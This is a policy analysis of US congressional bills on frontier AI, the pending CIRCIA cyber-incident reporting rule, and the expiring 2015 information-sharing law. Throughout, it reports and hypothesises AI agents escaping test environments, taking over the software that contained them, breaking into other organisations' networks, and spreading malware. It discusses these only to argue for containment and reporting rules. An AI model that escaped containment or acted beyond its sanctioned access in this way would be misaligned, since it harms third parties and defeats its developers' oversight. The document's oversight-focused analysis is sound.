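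SAFE AI is the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Johnson reports that companies would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, disclose how they use AI to do research autonomously, and pay civil penalties for violations.

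SAFE AI's most important provision for infrastructure would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A victim such as Hugging Face would no longer have to show, as it must under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, that someone at OpenAI meant to break in.

The simpler kill switch bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). Supporters compare it to fitting brakes on a car. These powers would not work on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, prepared a separate kill switch bill in the Senate.

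### One escape under the four bills

The table uses a hypothetical case in which a very large developer is testing an unreleased model's hacking ability, and an agent escapes and breaks into a regional hospital's network. It assumes each bill is fully in force. Day 1 is the day the developer realizes the agent is its own, which may be a week after the break-in. Hashim and colleagues give no incident-reporting deadline for MONITOR or SAFE AI, so the rows for those bills mainly show what the government or the hospital could do.

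| | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (July text) | Developer tells law enforcement if patients are in imminent danger | Developer reports to Commerce if it has lost control of the model | Developer has answered any urgent report from its outside assessor |
| MONITOR | Model has no approval for release | Regulator can take the escape into account | Developer still needs approval to release the model |
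| SAFE AI | Commerce can order an emergency halt | Evaluators inside the company can examine the test | Hospital can seek compensation from the developer |
| Kill switch bill | Government can shut the model down | Government can restrict it instead | Restrictions can continue if the law allows |

The day 30 entry for FRONTIER depends on the outside assessor. If the assessor decides on day 1 that its earlier approval of the developer's safety practices no longer holds, it has seven days to report this. The developer then has 21 days, until day 29, to tell Commerce what it will do. That is reasonably fast for fixing a test environment but far too slow for a hospital with an intruder in its network. Commerce could also order a new assessment at any time.

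A shutdown power would help on day 1 only if officials knew about the escape, so it also needs a reporting duty. Shutting down the model would not clean up the hospital's computers, just as shutting down Claude Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious software it spread during Anthropic's tests.

The pending CIRCIA rule may eventually require the hospital to report too. The hospital could then report an unknown intruder to CISA while the developer identified that intruder in a confidential report to Commerce. Congress could fix this with one sentence requiring the developer to notify the victim and CISA as soon as it identifies the affected network. Of the changes discussed here, this would probably help infrastructure operators the most at the least cost.

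### The push for containment language

After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's original sponsors, wanted to add language to the bill on containing models. He also pressed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

The July text needed the addition because it has no specific requirement to keep an agent inside its test environment, though it does require a large developer to explain how it protects model weights from theft. A company could therefore follow a framework that guards against intruders but pays little attention to agents escaping. The text was printed on July 22, one day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the sponsors had almost no time to learn from it.

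Judging by the two companies' accounts of what went wrong, a containment clause should require developers to check that a test environment has no route to the internet before each hacking test, monitor the test as it runs, and give a named person the authority to stop it. After an escape, it should bar them from resuming until someone outside the test team has reviewed the repairs. In July, OpenAI waited only two days before resuming. These duties apply to any model design, so Congress could put them in the law and leave technical details to the regulator.

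It is unclear whether Trahan's revision includes such a clause. Subramanyam's proposal and FRONTIER's reporting duty would work best together, because a clear containment standard would make it easier to tell when a developer had lost control.

### Slow rules and a new office without money

The July FRONTIER text partly addresses Representative Eric Burlison's objection that the technology will have changed by the time a rule takes effect. It puts the 72-hour reporting duty and the penalties in the statute, so they would not have to wait for a long rulemaking, although Commerce would have 180 days to set up a way to file reports. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue the main rules and would have to review the rules on safety frameworks every year.

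The bill would also require an organization that wants a license to assess developers to explain how its testing methods will keep pace with new models. The organization could lose its license if those methods become obsolete. Obernolte argued that regulation must keep pace "without undermining American innovation," according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill would focus on only a handful of companies.

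Burlison still has a point. Agencies often miss deadlines like these, and CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, still has no final rule. FRONTIER's coverage could also become outdated, because the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

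The objection is stronger against SAFE AI because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, longer than Anthropic expected other companies to need to match Mythos. But Commerce would get its emergency power almost immediately, so the government could respond to an obvious danger while it wrote the rest of the rules.

Staffing may be a bigger problem than the pace of rulemaking. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill does not mention CAISI and creates the new under secretary's office with little more than a definition. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than normal federal salaries. FRONTIER dropped both provisions. The office needs that money because it must write three rules in 180 days, license assessors and read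 incident reports. SAFE AI would need even more staff because the government would do the testing itself.

A developer would choose its outside assessor from the licensed organizations, which gives assessors a reason to avoid upsetting clients. To counter this, the July text includes conflict-of-interest rules and would let Commerce revoke an assessor's license if models it had approved proved unsafe. But the text also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury, so a hospital that lost only money could not sue even a careless assessor.

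The assessors would also apply a fairly loose test, accepting a developer's safety measures if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Anyone confident enough about the benefits could use this test to justify a dangerous model. Containment duties that apply regardless of a model's benefits would be harder to argue away.

### State laws and the industry's objection

The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Policy Gradients, which called the bill unusually promising, describes this as a response to heavy criticism of the Great American AI Act for overriding state rules.

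None of the three newer texts overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift. CCIA, a technology trade group, still wants a single national rulebook. Its side had already lost on this issue in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The industry's complaint about paperwork is reasonable, because a company dealing with an escaped agent should not have to report it on several forms in the first three days. Congress could solve this by creating one federal report and asking states to accept it, while leaving them free to set stricter safety rules. FRONTIER's system for sharing reports with state attorneys general would be a good place to start.

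Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Members should ask the company how the draft fits with its public support for mandatory tests.

### A new caucus and new majorities

The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members launched on November 19, could help win Republican votes for these bills. Its chairs are Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who also cosponsored SAFE AI; George Whitesides, a California Democrat; and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Smalley reports that the caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief members after AI security incidents. Its founding document warns that AI hacking tools pose acute risks to critical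 infrastructure.

A caucus is an informal group that cannot issue subpoenas, hold committee votes or send bills to the floor. Its briefings could still help members who sit on no committee with jurisdiction and would otherwise learn about an incident from the news. The caucus is a small share of the House, but its Republican members matter because the White House has steadily opposed regulating AI.

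By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal that month for House leaders to act immediately. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect three proposals to advance: Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley and Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence.

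Democrats retake Congress in January 2027, Hashim and colleagues write. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote.

| Committee | What changes for AI oversight |
|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Trahan's party controls a committee central to FRONTIER |
| House Homeland Security | A Democrat takes over the hearings on AI and hacking, and decides whether to pursue the report on Chinese models |
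| House Oversight | Democrats can pursue the investigations they promised on December 2, with subpoenas if needed |
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell, now the senior Democrat, is the likely chair |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | A Democratic chair gains the power to issue subpoenas without Republican consent |

Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, unveiled a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress and could then combine the best parts. SAFE AI's liability provision and FRONTIER's reporting deadline, for example, would fit easily into one bill.

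The new majorities make hearings and subpoenas much more likely, but they do less to help a bill become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Maloy is SAFE AI's only Republican backer, and FRONTIER has lost Obernolte's formal support for now. A narrow bill on containment and incident reports probably has the best chance, because it would address breaches that both parties have condemned and would not require President Trump to accept a licensing system.

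## The pending rule on reporting cyber incidents

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, before AI agents could break into networks on their own. The law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Neither requirement is in force, because both depend on a final rule that CISA had to issue by October 2025. The draft reached the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still under review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

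The draft is not public. The best guide to it is CISA's April 2024 proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, though the final version may be narrower.

### Who would have to report, and what

The proposal covers any organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too big to count as a small business under federal standards. It also covers organizations of any size that meet a test for their sector. These include hospitals with at least 100 beds, water systems serving more than 3,300 people, local governments with at least 50,000 residents, and federally insured credit unions.

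CISA estimated that the rule would affect 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports over an 11-year period ending in 2033, or about two reports for every three organizations. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion. Industry's largest cost would be reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records. Writing the reports would cost less than either.

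An organization would have to report an incident that causes any of the following:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems;
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations, such as a water plant's pumps;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services;
- unauthorized access that came through a cloud company, another outside provider or a compromised supplier.

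The proposal would require a report only if the harm has happened. A utility that catches and blocks an AI agent testing passwords on its login page would not have to report the attempt to CISA. The proposal also excludes lawful government activity and good-faith hacking that the system's owner asked for, such as a security test.

These definitions would probably not cover the failure that Representative Delia Ramirez described in June, in which a defensive AI system wrongly cuts off a city's water. The proposal defines a cyber incident as something that endangers a system or its information "without lawful authority," but the city would have authorized its defensive system to act. CISA could therefore receive reports of every serious break-in at a water utility without learning about outages caused by AI products meant to prevent them.

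### Deadlines, protections and enforcement

Under the U.S. Code, the 72-hour reporting period starts when an organization "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, which may be some time after the first alert. CISA cannot set an earlier deadline. An organization that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to report. The organization must also send updates when it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. The proposed rule would also require it to keep logs, malware samples and messages from the attackers for at least two years.

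CISA has to pass each report to the relevant sector risk management agency within 24 hours, so the Environmental Protection Agency would quickly hear about an attack on a water system. This would partly fix the problem of one agency holding information that another needs.

Reports are exempt from freedom-of-information laws. Nobody can sue an organization for filing one or use the report as evidence in court, and regulators generally can't use information they got only from the report to punish the organization. These protections don't cover the incident itself, so a patient whose records were stolen could still sue the hospital and seek its ordinary security logs.

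If CISA suspects that an organization has failed to report, it can ask for information and, after 72 hours without an adequate answer, issue a subpoena. The attorney general can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish defiance as contempt. CISA can also refer federal contractors to officials who can bar them from government work. The proposal has no fine for reporting late, but answers to a subpoena do not get the protections that a report would have had.

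The U.S. Code exempts state, local, tribal and territorial governments from all of these enforcement powers. A city-owned water utility would have the same duty to report as a privately owned one, but CISA could not subpoena it if it failed to report. This is a significant weakness in the water sector because local governments run many of the systems.

### A water company's deadlines

Suppose the rule takes effect as CISA proposed it. A publicly traded company supplies water to 60,000 people and to a military base. The contract for the base requires the company to report cyber incidents to the Defense Department. At 9 a.m. on Monday, staff find an intruder in the billing system. At 2 p.m., they confirm that the intruder has encrypted the system and that the company can no longer bill customers. On Tuesday, executives decide that the attack matters to investors. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the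 company pays a ransom. On Friday, it learns that the intruder also copied customers' bank details.

| Report | Clock starts | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Monday, 9 a.m., when staff discover the intrusion | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| CISA, ransom payment | Wednesday, 10 a.m., when the company pays | Thursday, 10 a.m. |
| CISA, incident | Monday, 2 p.m., when staff reasonably believe it is reportable | Thursday, 2 p.m. |
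| CISA, update | Friday, when staff learn about the bank details | Promptly |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Tuesday, when executives decide it is material | The following Monday |
| Customers and state officials | Friday, under a typical state breach law | Depends on the state |

Because the company paid within the first 72 hours, it could combine its two initial reports to CISA into one, due by 2 p.m. on Thursday. If it had already reported the incident on Tuesday, it would have to report the payment separately by 10 a.m. on Thursday.

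Even with a combined report, the company must make at least five filings. Its lawyers also have to decide when each reporting period began, since the Defense Department's starts when the company discovers the incident and CISA's starts when the company reasonably believes one has occurred. The staff who can answer the lawyers' questions are probably also working to restore the billing system.

A city-owned utility of the same size would not have to file with the SEC. One serving 3,000 people would probably not have to report to CISA either, although state law might still require it to tell customers about the stolen bank details.

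### How many federal rules overlap

CISA counted more than three dozen federal incident-reporting requirements in 2024. In July 2026, GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. That larger number has circulated since, but most of the regulations may have nothing to do with reporting. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that works with utilities, points out that only two of the 19 rules GAO assigned to the energy sector require incident reports.

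GAO also heard complaints from six industry representatives at a panel in July. Some described a credit union that might have to report one incident to its regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and to investors within four business days under SEC rules, using a different definition of an incident for each report. GAO chose participants from organizations that had already commented on CIRCIA or on overlapping rules, so they were likely to have complaints. But the deadlines they described are real, and credit unions had raised the same problem in 2024 in NAFCU's *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting*.

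Federal contractors that handle sensitive government data will also have to report breaches within 72 hours under rules that were close to completion in October, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026).

Congress tried to limit duplicate reporting in CIRCIA, which lets an organization skip the report to CISA if it must already send similar information to another federal agency on a similar schedule and that agency has agreed to share it. But *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) points out that the 2024 proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

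The Defense Department would be a good place to start reducing duplicate reporting. About 72,000 of the organizations the rule would cover are defense contractors that already report to the department, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. They make up nearly a quarter of the total, so one agreement between the department and CISA could remove a lot of duplication. Agencies can also share a form, as in the electricity sector, where grid operators can use the Energy Department's incident form for the reports their mandatory security standards require.

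A sharing agreement with the Defense Department would spare the water company only one filing, or perhaps two. A confidential report to CISA cannot replace the SEC filing, which informs investors of a financial risk, or the state notices, which tell customers to watch their bank accounts.

### Why the rule is late

CISA pushed back its target for the final rule before the legal deadline had passed. A regulatory agenda released in September 2025 moved the target to May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure*. In February 2026 the agency announced town halls on how to refine the rule's "scope and burdens," in the words of Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency to Hold Town Halls On Data Breach Reporting Changes* (2026). A lapse in DHS funding delayed these meetings until June. In July CISA moved its target to September, according to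 Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). It missed that target and sent the draft to the White House on October 1.

White House review of the rule can take up to 90 days, which would run until December 30. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) noted that many final rules clear review in a few weeks and urged companies to request meetings quickly. This rule had been under review for 40 days on November 10. The reporting deadlines will not apply immediately after publication. The Congressional Research Service had expected a 2025 rule to take effect in 2026, leaving Congress time to consider overturning it. A similar gap now would put the first mandatory reports in 2027.

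CISA has signaled that it may narrow the rule but has not promised to. Officials indicated that they would change their approach after an industry backlash, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*. At the town halls, many speakers wanted CISA to drop the test based on an organization's size and rely on the sector tests. Officials did not agree but repeatedly asked for exact wording and objective criteria. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

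Fein and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, still think the requirements are unlikely to change substantially. The two deadlines are in the statute, so CISA can't relax them without Congress. It has much more freedom to decide who must report and which incidents count.

### Whether the reports would reveal AI

The 2024 proposal lists no field for reporting whether an attacker used AI. A victim would have to describe the attacker's tactics and the vulnerabilities involved, and could mention AI there. But if some victims mention it and others don't, CISA cannot reliably count the attacks that involved AI.

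CISA could quickly add a question about AI to its web form without writing another rule. The proposal requires victims to answer any other question on the form, and CIRCIA exempts the program from the usual White House approval for new government paperwork.

Victims often won't know whether an attacker used AI, so the question would need careful wording. Google had to infer from the style of a script that criminals had used AI to write an exploit. CISA similarly said that whether a victim must report an attack should not depend on how novel or sophisticated it was, because neither the victim nor CISA may know that at first. A useful form would let victims answer "unknown" and describe any evidence they have. It would also distinguish between an attacker using AI to write an email and an AI agent carrying out the break-in.

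Under the proposal, victims would also report the identity and contact details of each "actor" they believe was responsible. In an autonomous intrusion, the actor could be the agent, the company that trained its model or the organization running it. CISA should ask for all three, because it would need to contact whoever can stop the agent.

CISA missed an opportunity to test such questions in the voluntary form it released on November 9. On the form, victims report whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, according to Mascellino. None of these categories is specific to AI. Victims also describe what happened using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' behavior, which should help CISA spot the same campaign at several organizations. But the ATT&CK description of a stolen password followed by a copied database would be much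 the same whether a person or an AI agent was responsible. CISA did not say whether it would use the form for mandatory reports.

### Whether an AI developer would have to report

The largest AI developers would almost certainly fall under the proposed rule. They are too big to count as small businesses, and the proposal separately covers companies that knowingly provide software or services to the federal government. If CISA drops the size test, as industry wants, developers with federal customers would still be covered, but some others might not be.

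CIRCIA requires the organization that "experiences" an incident to report it. That is normally the victim, so a developer doesn't have to report what its agent does just because the rule covers the developer. The table applies the 2024 proposal to five autonomous intrusions.

| What the agent does | Does the victim report? | Does the developer report? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuts down billing at a water system serving 20,000 people | Yes | No |
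| Takes over part of the developer's network, then shuts down the same billing system | Yes | Probably, but only about its own network |
| Takes over part of the developer's network and goes no further | There is no outside victim | Probably |
| Shuts down billing at a water system serving 2,000 people | Probably not | No |
| Copies patient records from a large hospital that never notices | No | No |

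In the second and third cases, the developer might argue that it had asked the agent to hack, so the exclusion for security tests applies. That argument would be weak if the agent was supposed to attack a practice target and instead took over the software that contained it, as happened at OpenAI in July. A court or CISA would still have to decide whether the developer's loss of control over its own network was substantial.

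The last case is the most worrying because the hospital's 72 hours to report cannot start until it has reason to believe something happened. The developer may find the intrusion in its own records, as Anthropic did with organizations that had noticed nothing, but CIRCIA would not require it to tell CISA or the hospital. If the developer did tell the hospital, the 72 hours would start. Requiring developers to notify victims, which the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not do, would therefore also make CIRCIA work better without changing CISA's rule.

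### What Congress would learn

Ramirez has complained that Congress lacks a baseline. Members have heard many alarming examples from Google, Anthropic and security companies but have no regular national count of serious incidents to compare them with. Without one, they cannot tell whether AI is causing more successful attacks on hospitals or companies have become better at noticing and publicizing them.

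CIRCIA would provide part of that baseline. Within 60 days after the rule takes effect, and every month after that, CISA must brief congressional leaders and the two homeland security committees on the number of reports, trends in attackers' methods and gaps in intelligence. Part of each briefing must be unclassified. House Energy and Commerce is not among the required recipients, so its chair should ask for the same figures.

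The baseline will be much more useful if CISA asks about AI from the first day. If it waits a year, members will have no earlier figures to compare with the first AI count. Even with a good form, the count would be a minimum, because it would include only the incidents that victims noticed and had to report.

The proposed rule would considerably widen the "soda straw" view that Nick Leiserson warned about on December 2, but it would still leave out small utilities, unnoticed intrusions and most of what developers learn about their own agents. On December 7, the White House told regulators to encourage more voluntary sharing (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). That may bring in some of the missing cases, but a developer worried about lawsuits has little reason to volunteer the worst ones.

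Several industry speakers at the town halls argued for a lighter rule, saying that the proposed definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of little value. If reporting had started in 2026, the agency's own estimate would work out to roughly 70 reports a day, and CISA has lost many of the people who might read them. Some speakers also worried that a database describing hundreds of companies' networks and unrepaired flaws would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service, or for an AI agent that could read all of it in minutes.

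The security concern is a good reason to ask for less technical detail in the first 72 hours, when a victim may not have fixed the flaw. Fein and colleagues think CISA may be willing to accept less at first, since organizations can send more later. The concern about volume is harder to judge. Software can sort reports and find patterns, and an incident that looks trivial at one utility may matter a great deal if 40 others report the same thing that week.

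A very narrow definition could also leave CISA with so few reports that trends would be hard to detect. The electricity sector's mandatory standard produced only 16 reports in its first four years, according to Ampyx Cyber, and none of them met the standard's own definition of a reportable incident. The number may have been low because the grid was well defended.

CISA could save industry more money and lose less information by narrowing which organizations must report than by narrowing which incidents they must report. Much of the cost comes from hundreds of thousands of organizations having to learn a rule that many of them will never use. Dropping the size test would exempt large companies whose failure would endanger nobody, while the sector tests would still cover hospitals, banks and the utilities that supply most water customers. CISA would need to check that this change did not also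 exempt AI developers with no federal customers, since such a developer may be the first to know that one of its agents has broken into someone else's network.

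## The 2015 information-sharing law and its repeated expiry

Companies often learn about an attack before the government does. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces their legal risk in passing on what they know. Sharing is voluntary, unlike the reports that CISA's pending rule would require. The law expires at midnight on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the House introduced a spending bill on December 8 that would keep the law in force until March 19, 2027. Congress had not passed the bill as of December 8.

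### What companies can share

The law covers cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a server that controls malware, a way to bypass a login check, or a vulnerability. A defensive measure is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule that blocks an attacker's server. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm other people's computers without their consent, such as a program that breaks into the attacker's server and wipes it.

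Both terms depend on the definition of a "cybersecurity threat," which is roughly an action, on or through a computer system, that could lead to an unauthorized attempt to harm the security of a system or its data. The definition excludes speech protected by the First Amendment. It also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement, so a website can't use the law to report someone merely for signing up under a false name. The terms-of-service exclusion now matters to AI developers because their terms forbid competitors from distilling their models.

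### How an indicator travels

Suppose a power company finds malware on an engineer's laptop. The malware arrived with a forged invoice and contacts a foreign server every ten minutes. The company's analysts record the server's address, a digital fingerprint of the malicious file and the email address the invoice came from.

Before sharing any of this, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. It must remove the engineer's name but can keep the sender's address because the address helps others recognize the email.

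The company can send the indicators to CISA by web form, email or an automated connection. CISA screens them again for personal data and passes them to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury and to the director of national intelligence. It also sends them to companies that have joined its exchange, normally without naming the source. A water utility on the exchange can then block the server before the same invoice reaches its staff.

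Companies can also share directly with each other or through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body that collects threat data for one sector. A company that receives a warning takes on no new legal duty to act on it.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the law had helped sharing between federal agencies and outside organizations. But some useful indicators were stuck in classified systems, and CISA had to upgrade its sharing tool to deal with poor data quality and delays. GAO reported that CISA had also signed agreements with 15 threat intelligence companies to help agencies that had technical trouble with the tool. Renewing the law would not solve these problems. An attacker can switch servers in an hour, so an indicator that arrives the next day may be useless even if sharing it was legal.

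### Four protections and their limits

| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Blocks suits over sharing or receiving indicators as the law allows | A company sharing with the government generally has to use the DHS process |
| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help each other against a threat | Does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or swapping customer lists |
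| Disclosure | Exempts what a company gives the government from freedom-of-information laws | A court can still order the company to produce its own records |
| Regulatory use | Stops agencies from using shared information to penalize a company's lawful activities | Agencies can use it to help develop cybersecurity rules |

All four apply only to the act of sharing, so customers could still sue the power company if its carelessness let the intruder black out a town.

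As the think tank CNAS (2026) explains, the law gives stronger protection, including a shield against lawsuits over the sharing, to information that companies share through designated DHS channels. An AI developer that gives the same information to CAISI or the NSA under a private agreement may not get that shield. This suits AI poorly because CAISI and the NSA are the agencies that test the models. Congress could fix this by letting CAISI receive indicators on the same terms as CISA.

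### Two lapses and a string of extensions

Congress passed the law in 2015 with a ten-year term. Since September 2025, Congress has extended it through spending bills. The law has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), which takes the dates of both lapses from CISA's guidance.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original ten-year term ends |
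| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | First lapse, lasting six weeks |
| November 2025 | Congress extends the law through January |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Second lapse, lasting three days |
| February 2026 | Congress extends the law through September |
| September 2026 | Congress extends the law to December 11 |
| December 8, 2026 | House introduces an extension to March 19, 2027 |

The House passed the spending bill containing the September extension with little opposition, by 370 votes to 48 (Santaliz, 2026, *House clears government shutdown threat before midterms*). The bill also continued the National Cybersecurity Protection System, which helps detect intrusions at civilian agencies, and a fund for modernizing federal computer systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

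When the law lapses, it still protects information that companies have already shared, but not anything they share afterward. They can continue sharing, but their lawyers have to check each exchange against antitrust law, privacy law and company contracts, which takes time.

The December extension is part of a larger disagreement over how to fund the government. Senate leaders want one large package that could include the annual defense bill and a renewal of Section 702, the surveillance authority that expired in June. House Republican leaders prefer a separate funding bill, according to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). If neither passes by Friday night, the law will lapse for a third time and the government will begin to shut down.

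### The fight over a long renewal

A longer renewal has wide support. The House included an extension through 2035 in the defense bill it passed on July 22. In the Senate, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and Republican Mike Rounds have pushed for a ten-year extension with no other changes. Matishak reports that the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal.

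The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Peters's committee. Paul says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The provision would bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict what people post, Bureaucracy Times reports.

Paul's concern is reasonable, since a government that can pressure platforms in private can suppress speech without passing a law. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court did not settle when such pressure becomes unconstitutional, because it found that the plaintiffs had no standing. But the 2015 law is an odd place to address the problem. It gives CISA no power over social media posts, and its definition of a threat already excludes protected speech. The law mostly gives Paul leverage, because Congress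 has to renew it and could easily ignore a separate bill about speech.

Civil liberties groups, including EFF, opposed the law in 2015 partly because its text requires companies to remove only the unrelated personal information they know about. The AI-assisted surveillance that Matthew Guariglia of EFF warned about in June makes that gap more serious. An unchanged ten-year renewal would keep the 2015 privacy standard until 2035, even though AI could also help companies find and remove personal details.

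Business groups have tried to use the annual defense bill to get around Paul. Their coalition has 35 members (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They include associations of infrastructure operators, and they argue that AI threats make renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). In their November 1 letter, the groups wrote that how fast defenders share information "depends on the legal certainty" the law provides.

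This is a good argument in principle. If AI lets an attacker exploit a new flaw within hours, a day of legal review could make a warning useless. The groups' members like being protected from lawsuits, but the protection does the public fairly little harm because it does not cover the breach itself.

A longer extension may become easier to pass in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul stops chairing the committee. Matishak expects Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire to replace him, and James Lankford of Oklahoma has said he would seek to be the committee's top Republican. A stopgap to March 19 would give the new leaders about ten weeks to agree on a longer extension. Paul could still slow a bill on the Senate floor, but he could no longer block a committee vote on it.

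### What happened to sharing during the lapses

There is little evidence that the lapses did much damage. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a nonprofit through which security companies exchange threat data. He told Roll Call in October that he had not seen much change in sharing without a long-term extension, according to Bureaucracy Times.

Daniel is well placed to notice a change, but his members may be the least likely to stop sharing threat data, because it is part of their business and they already have agreements with one another. A hospital or small utility with a cautious lawyer is more likely to hold back, and that would be hard for outsiders to notice.

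The lapses were also poor tests of how companies would behave without the law. The first coincided with a government shutdown, so any drop in reports to CISA could have been due to staff absences. The second lasted only from a Saturday to Tuesday. Both times, companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law, and they might behave differently if they thought it had expired permanently.

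CISA could settle much of this by publishing how many indicators it receives each month and how many organizations send them. Congress could then compare October 2025 with the months around it, without revealing anything about any particular company. Until then, the case for renewal rests mainly on the view that keeping the protections has few drawbacks and on a plausible guess about how lawyers behave.

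### The November GAO report

GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a broader study of AI in cyberattacks and defense, on November 20. Auditors reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multiday meeting of experts. They concluded that AI increases the reach and impact of familiar kinds of attack. In February 2026, for example, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords and no second login step. In June, another attacker used a team of AI agents to test malware against different security products and find ways past them.

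GAO found that AI helps defenders search code for vulnerabilities and sort through large amounts of network data. But there are no widely accepted criteria for judging how well a generative AI system attacks or defends, which makes it hard for a hospital to compare products. Several experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges.

According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO also says experts are concerned that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. The report adds that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the 2015 law predates generative AI. It does not mention that the law was about to expire.

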